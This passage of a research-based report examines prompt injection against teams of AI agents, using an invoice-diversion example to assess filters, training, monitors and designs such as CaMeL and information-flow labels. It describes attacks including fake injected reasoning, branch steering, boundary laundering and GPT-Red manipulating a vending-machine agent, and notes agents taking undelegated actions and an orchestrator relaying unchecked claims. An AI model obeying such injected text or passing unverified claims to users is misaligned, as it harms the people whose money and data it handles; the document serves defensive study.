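They then added four defences. Agents signed their messages and attached provenance records. A filter at each agent's boundary looked for instructions, checked the format and limited the length. A gateway restricted each agent to the tools for its role. A monitor looked for unusual communication patterns.

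| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Inter-agent | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing appears to cut inter-agent injection by 91%, which is hard to explain from how signatures work. Paul and Nandy say injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but they don't need to, because the attacker in this study controls only the content that agents read. The hostile message therefore comes from a genuine agent that the attacker has fooled, and that agent still holds a valid key. In case A, the reading agent would sign the attacker's account number just as it signs any other.

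The drop must have another cause. For example, the provenance records could expose a request from outside the normal chain of delegation, or the drop could come from the design of the test. If the researchers placed unsigned hostile messages on the channel, the receivers would have quarantined them just for lacking a signature. Quarantining unsigned messages is the only rule for receivers that the paper spells out.

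The reported average success rate of 2.8% is also hard to reconcile with Paul and Nandy's claim that signing stops three of the four inter-agent routes. Attacks through the fourth route, overlong messages, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing left that route alone and reduced the others to zero, the average would be 28 ÷ 4 = 7%.

The overall result doesn't quite add up either. Weighted by the number of routes, the last row of the table gives

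(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 14 = 3.2%,

but the paper reports 4.2%. The same calculation for the first row does give the reported 31.2%. The discrepancy makes the defences look slightly worse than they were, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the combination helped. It does make the decimal places hard to trust.

A real attacker would probably do better than these figures, because the researchers revised their attack texts to get past the original prompts but did not revise them again after adding the defences. The three models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

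All four defences together added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical task, about 30% of tasks would have at least one false alarm.

Restricting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but inter-agent injection stayed at 31%. A fooled agent can still mislead another agent that has the tool the attack needs, as the reading agent does in case A.

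### Limits outside the model

The gateway did what it was meant to without having to recognise an attack. Models are poor at restricting themselves. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 injection cases each. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash decided on each step as they went, the attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases. Writing a plan first helped most models, but the paper concludes that they need stronger controls on their privileges.

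*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs each agent in a compartment with permission to call only certain functions. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine, enforces those permissions. In both versions of their AgentDojo test, the researchers showed the model every function, so that only the permissions differed. They also assumed an attacker who could fool the model. Under attack, the fooled model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it had no permission to use, and the kernel refused all of them. A working kernel should refuse every such call, so the number of attempts is the more informative result.

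A related approach hides a risky tool from the model until the task calls for it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) explains that an agent can't call a tool that isn't available, however cleverly the attacker words the injection. That is true almost by definition, but the approach stops helping when the task needs the tool, as when the payment agent has to make a payment.

Limits on what the agent does with a permitted tool can narrow this gap. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared defences in the prompt with a program that checks each action against the current task. In a simulation with a persistent attacker, every combination of prompt defences eventually failed, while the program allowed no severe actions. The simulation assumed that prompt defences wear down under repeated attack, so their failure partly resulted from that assumption. Some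 minor harm got past the program, and human review of actions that involved untrusted data reduced this harm by 62%. Without the program, human review failed when the attacker flooded reviewers with approval requests, unless there was a fixed cap on approvals.

Access limits and sandboxes have been studied less than the attacks they would contain. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Hossain, Hossain and Ansari reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with inputs to the model, such as injections and jailbreaks, while only 4.7% dealt with the agent's subsequent actions, including tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

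### A healthcare company's agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a healthcare technology company protects nine agents built with OpenClaw. An audit found that the conditions for case C were already in place. One agent's start-up file contained 12 secret keys, and any program on the same machine could read another file with all the agent's credentials.

The company's design has four layers:

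- A sandbox intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, so that malicious code can't reach the host machine or other agents.
- A proxy, a separate program beside the agent, holds the secret keys. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them.
- Network rules give each type of agent a list of permitted addresses. A research agent, for example, can contact Anthropic, GitHub and the project-management service Linear, and nothing else.
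- Software labels the source of each message, and the prompt tells the model to distrust outside content.

The sandbox would not have prevented Triedman and colleagues' attack, in which a false error report led agents to run an attacker's code, but it would have limited what the code could damage. The proxy stops an intruder who takes over an agent from copying the key and using it elsewhere, though they can still send requests through the proxy for as long as they have access.

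Maiti calls the labels and prompt instructions the "most brittle" layer because they work only if the model follows them. Han's forged line shows how that can fail. The other three layers don't depend on the model following instructions.

There is less evidence for the whole design than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the architecture as deployed, but according to the paper's account of the 90 days of work, the company was still moving to the full four-layer version. During that period the company mainly added firewalls, tighter file permissions, network logging and prompt rules.

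Maiti also reports that the design covers nine of eleven problems documented by an earlier study of OpenClaw agents, but the paper's table supports only eight. Of the other three, one is partly covered, one is outside the design's scope and one is an example of good behaviour that needs no defence. Two of the eight, including the one in which someone corrupted an agent through a document it trusted, depend entirely on the prompt layer. The count comes from matching each problem to a defence on paper, and no one ran the attacks against the finished system.

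In the invoice system, the payment agent's network rules would have to permit the bank's address, and the proxy would have to add the access token to payment requests. The $18,400 request in cases A and B would therefore pass through both, unless the proxy also checked the account number against those of approved suppliers.

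## Can training and filters make agents ignore injected instructions?

The controls described so far mostly limit what an attacker gains by fooling a model. Developers also try to make models harder to fool by training them to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, marking untrusted text so that models can recognise it, and running filters that screen what a model reads and does. If any of these worked every time, the reading agent would not act on the hidden line in case A and the $18,400 would reach the supplier.

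### Ranking instructions by source

A model can learn to prioritise instructions by their source, using a ranking that OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a web page or tool result. To teach the ranking, the model's trainers collect conversations in which instructions of different ranks conflict, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, the model earns the reward by summarising the email and forwarding nothing.

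The model can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because a user may ask a coding agent to follow the set-up steps on a web page. The model has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write an injected instruction to look as though it does.

In a team, messages from other agents also need a place in the ranking. One sensible arrangement would be to treat the orchestrator's assignments like a user's requests and the other agents' reports like tool results. A fooled reading agent could then pass information to the orchestrator but not give it orders, though a fooled orchestrator could still command all the other agents.

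Even a perfect ranking covers only instructions. The attacker in case A could replace the order to record a new account number with a statement that the supplier's number has changed. The reading agent's job is to copy the account number from the email, so it would record the attacker's number without disobeying anyone, as an accounts clerk might well do.

### Training against an automated attacker

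This kind of training needs many attacks, and people can't write them fast enough. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an early attempt to automate the work, trained a language model to write injections. It rewarded the model both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts, since an attacker rewarded only for success can settle on one trick and repeat it. By December 2025, OpenAI was using automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

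OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger version, which used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red controls one part of a simulated environment, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or a tool's output. It writes an injection, sees how the defending model responds and tries again. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't earn it by refusing everything. All the models train at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders learn to resist the familiar ones.

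After training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases in scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

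OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training examples.

Attacks written by other people are a better test. The security firm Gray Swan collects indirect injections from public competitions, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares models on 1,130 of them. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The 20.0% and the 0.05% measure different things, but the two OpenAI models were tested on the same attacks, and their similar results suggest that the latest round of training added little protection against them.

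OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and failures on the company's own indirect injections fell from 3.77% of queries to 0.21%. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement may come from filters, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on.

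### Marking untrusted text

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's filters and spotlighting, the company's method of marking untrusted input to set it apart from the rest of the prompt. Software can put delimiters around an email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole email in a format such as Base64. The system prompt then instructs the model to treat text in this form as data and not to obey it.

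Delimiters are the easiest of the three methods to defeat, because an attacker who guesses them can write a closing delimiter and continue outside the marked area. Marking every word prevents this, since the software also marks whatever the attacker writes. Encoding also prevents it but needs a model that decodes text reliably. With all three methods, the model still reads the planted instruction and may follow it.

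Tagging applies the same idea to text that agents write. Lee and Tiwari's name labels did little alone, but limited the spread of injections much more when combined with other safeguards. In case A, the label would correctly name the reading agent and give the orchestrator no reason to distrust the account number.

### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A filter is separate from the agent it protects, so text that fools the agent won't necessarily fool the filter. Anthropic uses prompt injection probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. A classifier then checks the model's tool calls and blocks potentially dangerous ones. Anthropic offers this combination in some products as "auto mode".

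Suppose the probes and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks. Together they would miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but up to 10% if the same attacks got past both. A polite notice that a supplier has changed banks might get past both, because it and the resulting payment look like ordinary business.

Dividing the work among agents makes filtering harder, because a filter that checks one agent at a time doesn't have access to both the injected instruction and the action it leads to. The agent that reads the hidden line only writes a record, and the payment agent then moves the money without receiving that line.

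False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 95% of injections but flags 1% of harmless emails. It will flag about 101 emails in every 10,000, and only about one will be an attack. An employee who has to review them all may start approving them without looking.

Filters also differ a lot in quality. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

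### Looking for the compromised agent

In a team, a detector can also check for an agent that has started to behave oddly. SentinelAgent, for example, represents the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as the lines between them. Some detectors use the embeddings of an agent's messages to give it a suspicion score, and the system cuts the agent off from the others if the score is too high. Other detectors analyse traffic rather than wording, such as who contacts whom and how often.

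Embeddings fail when hostile messages resemble harmless ones, and the limit is mathematical. Let *P* be the distribution of embeddings for harmless messages and *Q* the distribution for hostile ones. For any detector that uses only the embeddings,

(share of hostile messages caught) − (share of harmless messages flagged) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If attackers word their messages so that the distance is 0.1, a detector that catches 90% of hostile messages must flag at least 80% of harmless ones. A better detector can't avoid this, because the embeddings lack the information it needs.

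The attacker in case A wouldn't have to imitate a normal message, because the reading agent's record differs from the correct one by only a few digits. Adding traffic data doesn't help either, because the agents exchange the same number of messages in the same order as usual.

Monitoring traffic between agents should be more useful against a worm, because its spread can change which agents contact each other. That fits Paul and Nandy's tests, in which monitoring did far more against cascading attacks than against poisoned documents.

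### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

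In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of outside content. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes a marketing email that the assistant will read. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

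The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was highest for agents using tools such as email and shopping services (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Although most attempts failed, at least one succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

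Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. But the rates include clumsy first attempts, and participants couldn't continue the conversation after the agent responded. Most models also ran without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Dziemian and colleagues caution against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

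The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, so the participants were not running out of ideas. The most effective of 27 strategies, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, was to insert fake reasoning written as if the model had already decided to do what the attacker wanted. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the same strategy, which succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time in OpenAI's tests and now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

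One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel. Together, they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 attacks in the follow-up test that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company therefore can't rely on mixing models to stop an injection from spreading through a team of agents, because an attack that beats the most resistant model may also work on the rest.

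Robustness depended more on who made the model than on how capable it was. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and could have been due to chance. Training a model specifically to resist injections did not guarantee robustness either. Meta trained SecAlign-70B for this purpose, but Dziemian and colleagues include it in a group of openly available models they describe as generally less robust.

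Attack success rates against the same model can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, but 2.5% of the time on a selection of attacks that had already beaten at least one model. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

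### What the newer system cards report

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 injection attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has separate results for three settings. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on. The safeguards were probes in the first two settings and auto mode in the browser.

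| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards | Scenarios broken despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 by a large margin in every setting, but the coding result probably understates the risk. Anthropic describes these tests as adaptive, meaning that attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model. In the coding test, however, Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on earlier models, and its attacks were then tried on Opus 5. In the competition, attacks developed on weaker models often failed on stronger ones, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably achieve a success rate above 0.56%.

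The browser result reflects auto mode's protection more than the model's own resistance. Without auto mode, 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. With auto mode, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, so the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break in ten attempts is about 2.3%. The card doesn't specify whether the attack writers could practise against auto mode.

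### From one attempt to fifteen

The Gray Swan results in the Opus 5 card make it possible to check whether repeated attempts are independent. If each succeeds with probability 0.2%, as for Opus 5, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

Anthropic measured 2.0%. The same calculation also overshoots for other models:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
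|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding could account for much of the gap for Opus 5. A true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and give 2.2% over 15 attempts. Rounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A more likely explanation is that some of the benchmark's 28 scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If Opus 5 were completely safe in 27 of them and failed 5.6% of the time in the other, the average attack success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and about 2.1% for 15, close to what Anthropic measured. The real split is surely less extreme, but the computer-use test did show this pattern. Every successful attack on Opus 5 came from the same one of its 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

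The gap is therefore less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who keeps emailing one well-protected company gains less from each new attempt than the formula predicts, but an attacker who emails many companies will find the vulnerable ones. At an average success rate of 0.2%, one attempt on each of 1,000 companies would produce two successes on average, worth $36,800 in total if each diverted a payment like the one in case A. A company also can't work out its own risk from the average, because its system might resemble the one scenario that fails.

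These calculations also assume a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who learned from each failure could succeed more often than the measured 2.0%, or even the 3.0%.

Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, because Gray Swan had added newer attacks by the time it tested Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on the older set and 27.0% on the newer one. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, while Astra had them.

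### A weakness in Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test, but also a greater likelihood than its predecessors of following some malicious instructions.

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* describes what is probably the same weakness. The model sometimes follows instructions inside text that a user has pasted into a message. The guide recommends marking pasted text. Ranking instructions by source fails here because the attacker's words arrive in the user's message, which the model is trained to follow.

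This could matter more in a team of agents than in a chat. If a subordinate agent receives the orchestrator's messages as though they came from a user, an orchestrator that pastes a supplier's email into an assignment gives the email a user's authority. The software connecting the agents would need to mark the pasted text.

### Nearly solved or never solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case based on the 129 browser scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

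Anthropic has a good argument that its tests overstate the danger. The attackers in its tests can optimise against the scenarios and make many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system works, and each failed attempt risks detection.

The argument is weaker when attackers can build a copy of their target. GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one, although OpenAI gave it a description of the system and a close replica. Anyone can download OpenClaw and practise on it in private for as long as they like.

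Sceptics can also point to earlier defences that looked almost perfect until they faced stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises researchers for testing defences on fixed lists of known attacks. Its attackers adapted to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test reported in February, but the later Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time in the coding test in July's card. The tests may have differed in many ways, which is a reason to be cautious about both numbers.

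Training and filters have made successful attacks much rarer, but they are not a complete solution. They may be enough for an agent that only summarises emails. A payment agent needs stronger assurance, because attackers can choose their wording and how many companies to target, and one success makes up for many failures. More convincing evidence would come from outsiders attacking the finished product with its filters on. Anthropic paid people to attack earlier models, but the programme for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out.

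Most of these figures also concern single agents. The tests measure whether an agent obeys text in a web page, a file or a tool's output, not whether an orchestrator accepts false claims from a subordinate that an attacker has already fooled. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment section, and the review criticised the section's limited coverage of teams of agents. It cited internal reports that Opus 5, when directing other agents, can pass on their claims to users without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include teams in future assessments. In case A, an orchestrator that didn't check its subordinates' claims would approve the attacker's account number even if it had resisted every injection in the tests.

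## Can a system stay safe when one of its models is fooled?

Some designers assume that the model reading the supplier's email will obey the hidden line. They arrange the rest of the system so that this does little harm, mainly by keeping untrusted text away from any model that chooses actions.

### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the name.

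In the invoice system, the privileged model would have the controller fetch the supplier's email and store it as $VAR1. It would then have the quarantined model find the account number in $VAR1, with the answer stored as $VAR2. The privileged model would then request a payment to $VAR2, and the controller would fill in the digits when it makes the transfer. The hidden line may fool the quarantined model completely, but that model can't start a transfer, and the privileged model never reads the line.

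Willison's one exception lets the quarantined model answer the privileged model directly if the controller can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". He still called his solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and a single leak of untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat it.

The pattern also has a gap that Willison didn't notice at the time: $VAR2 may contain the attacker's account number.

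### A plan written as a program

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system described by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, addresses this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could get the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker without reading an injected instruction.

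CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the Python language, using only the user's request. A program for one supplier's payment might look like this:

```
order   = get_purchase_order(supplier)
email   = get_latest_email(supplier)
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
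```

A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from. Here `email` is untrusted because outsiders can write to the inbox, and `invoice` is untrusted because the quarantined model derived it from `email`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy written in advance. In Willison's example, the assistant may always read the latest email, but may send email only to trusted recipients. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

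CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and that approval requests can still wear users down.

### Protecting the action and protecting the data

Suppose the email from case A reaches this program. The hidden line can't add a second transfer, skip the comparison with the purchase order or forward the inbox to a stranger, because the program was complete before the email arrived. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. But the quarantined model still puts the attacker's account number in `invoice.account`, and without a policy on `pay`, the last line sends the $18,400 to that account.

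Preventing this requires a policy on the data. The company could require that the account number passed to `pay` come from its own record for that supplier. The email would then determine only the amount, which has to match the purchase order.

This rule is stricter than a list of approved accounts. With a list, the hidden line could still redirect the payment to another approved supplier, perhaps one that the attacker works for. Under this rule, the interpreter would refuse that supplier's account number because it came from the email.

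The rule also blocks a supplier that really has changed banks, so the company needs a way to turn an untrusted account number into a trusted one. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' memory, the only way is for the system to display the untrusted text exactly as it arrived and make a new trusted copy if the confirmation step accepts it. Safety then depends on that decision. An employee who calls the supplier on the phone number already on file would probably catch the fraud, but one who just clicks "approve" would not.

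An attacker may also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for everything that might appear there. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. In an attack the paper calls branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for handling cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

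In the payment program, an attacker who altered the amount could make the comparison fail and hold up a genuine payment. The plan would be much more dangerous if it had a branch that skipped the comparison for urgent invoices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a newer system, COBRA, that restricts the plan, the branch decisions and the details of each action. The paper lists the meaning of an action's effects among the problems COBRA leaves open.

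### Labels that spread

CaMeL's source tracking is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and blocks actions that the labels don't permit. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES around such labels at Microsoft. Its central rule is that an output carries the restrictions of all its inputs:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input *n*).

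The join of two or more labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Joining "trusted" and "untrusted" gives "untrusted", so a payment record based on a trusted purchase order and an untrusted email is untrusted. For secrecy, a label can list who may read something. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

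FIDES applies two main policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and a message can go only to people allowed to read everything in it. The policies can treat parts of a call differently. For example, they can let an untrusted web page supply the text of a message but not its recipient.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planner can read trusted results as they arrive, but sees only variable names in place of untrusted ones. The planner can also query a quarantined model about a hidden value and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer based on an untrusted email carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

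Restricting what a model can answer doesn't make its answer true. An eight-digit account number carries only about 27 bits (log₂ 10⁸), which is too few for a useful instruction but enough to redirect a payment. A false "yes" to "Has the supplier confirmed this account?" could be just as expensive.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual-model pattern and CaMeL among six design patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

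| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though the agent can't do work that requires reading them |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
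| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model plans using variable names | Supply a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply a false value, unless a policy blocks it |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's prompt, once it is no longer needed | Influence the step taken before the removal |

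Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce for an agent that collects the month's invoices. A separate, isolated model checks whether each file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be mistaken for one. This greatly reduces the risk of the agent sending other files to an attacker, but it doesn't help in case A, where the tampered email does contain an invoice.

Context minimisation is meant for hostile text in the user's own request, such as a paragraph pasted from an email. CaMeL's planner would read that paragraph as part of the request and could write the attacker's step into the program.

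### Safe agents that form an unsafe team

A team of agents can be unsafe even if every agent in it runs CaMeL, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). In their example, an orchestrator gets job applicants' details from a database agent and has a notification agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

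The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the planted text as untrusted, and their plans don't change. The orchestrator's program then inserts the summary, which contains the planted text, into a message that begins "Send this summary to Julie". The notification agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the planted text and adds the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to another.

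They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose agents form a tree, in which each takes orders from one parent, and at least one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agents can use the result of one call in the next call, some user request will let untrusted data affect the team's plan. Two agents are enough, because a parent can put a child's first answer into its second request to the same child.

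Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every assignment into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and a set of named values, which the planner can use but not see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each value keeps its label when it moves to another agent. In the invoice system, the payment agent would receive the instruction "Pay the invoice in the attached record", and the account number as a value labelled as coming from an email.

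Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a tree. Agents that message one another freely or share a memory would need further rules. It also inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss indirect influence. For example, if a program changes a value only when an email contains a certain word, an unchanged value also reveals something about the email, but the interpreter may still label it trusted.

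### Keeping labels through summaries and memory

Older tracking software follows data from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why this doesn't work for language models, which paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. The reading agent's record in case A might share no phrases with the hidden line that produced it.

A cautious system can avoid the problem by labelling everything an agent writes according to everything the agent has read. *Kairos* (2026) does this for each file or other location an agent writes to, noting that nobody has worked out how to track individual values through a model. *SafeFlow* (2026) aims for more precision by reconstructing how untrusted content moved between agents on its way to a risky action. It makes the final decision by fixed rules, but models supply some of the evidence, so the same events could lead to different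 decisions on different runs.

Labels also need to outlast the task. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES discards its labels when a run ends. MemLineage stores the label inside a signed memory entry, so nobody can change it undetected. If the reading agent saved the attacker's number to shared memory, the number would still be labelled as coming from an email during next month's payment run.

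Labels block more work the more faithfully they spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using teams whose agents remember everything they handle. Their labels marked sensitive data, but an "untrusted" label would spread in the same way. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that either introduced the restrictive label or ran under it.

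With five working agents, when four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, a star did about 5 percentage points worse than an ideal layout, a hierarchy 4 points and a ring 3 points. In a star, the orchestrator picks up the label of everything that passes through it. A mesh matched the ideal because data went straight to the agent that needed it. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every layout, but none of these changes eliminated label creep.

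The simulation used no language models, and the mesh's advantage comes with many more links to monitor. A star could avoid much of the problem if its orchestrator passed along variable names without ever reading the variables' contents, as multi-CaMeL does.

### Fixing who may ask whom

Besides labels to control what data can do, a team needs limits on which agents can assign work to which others. In the invoice system, the company could let only the orchestrator assign work to the other three agents, and accept a payment request only after the checking agent has reported a match. If ordinary code enforces these rules, a fooled reading agent can't order a payment or call in an agent that runs code.

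Tool permissions alone don't keep a system safe when one of its models is fooled, because an agent can act on something its permissions cover but nobody delegated to it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies such actions. In one attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 took them in nine runs out of ten, while two newer Claude models never did. A program that checked every action against a map of delegated resources stopped them all, which its design guarantees. A smaller model acting as a judge also caught them all and, by the study's main definition, blocked nothing legitimate.

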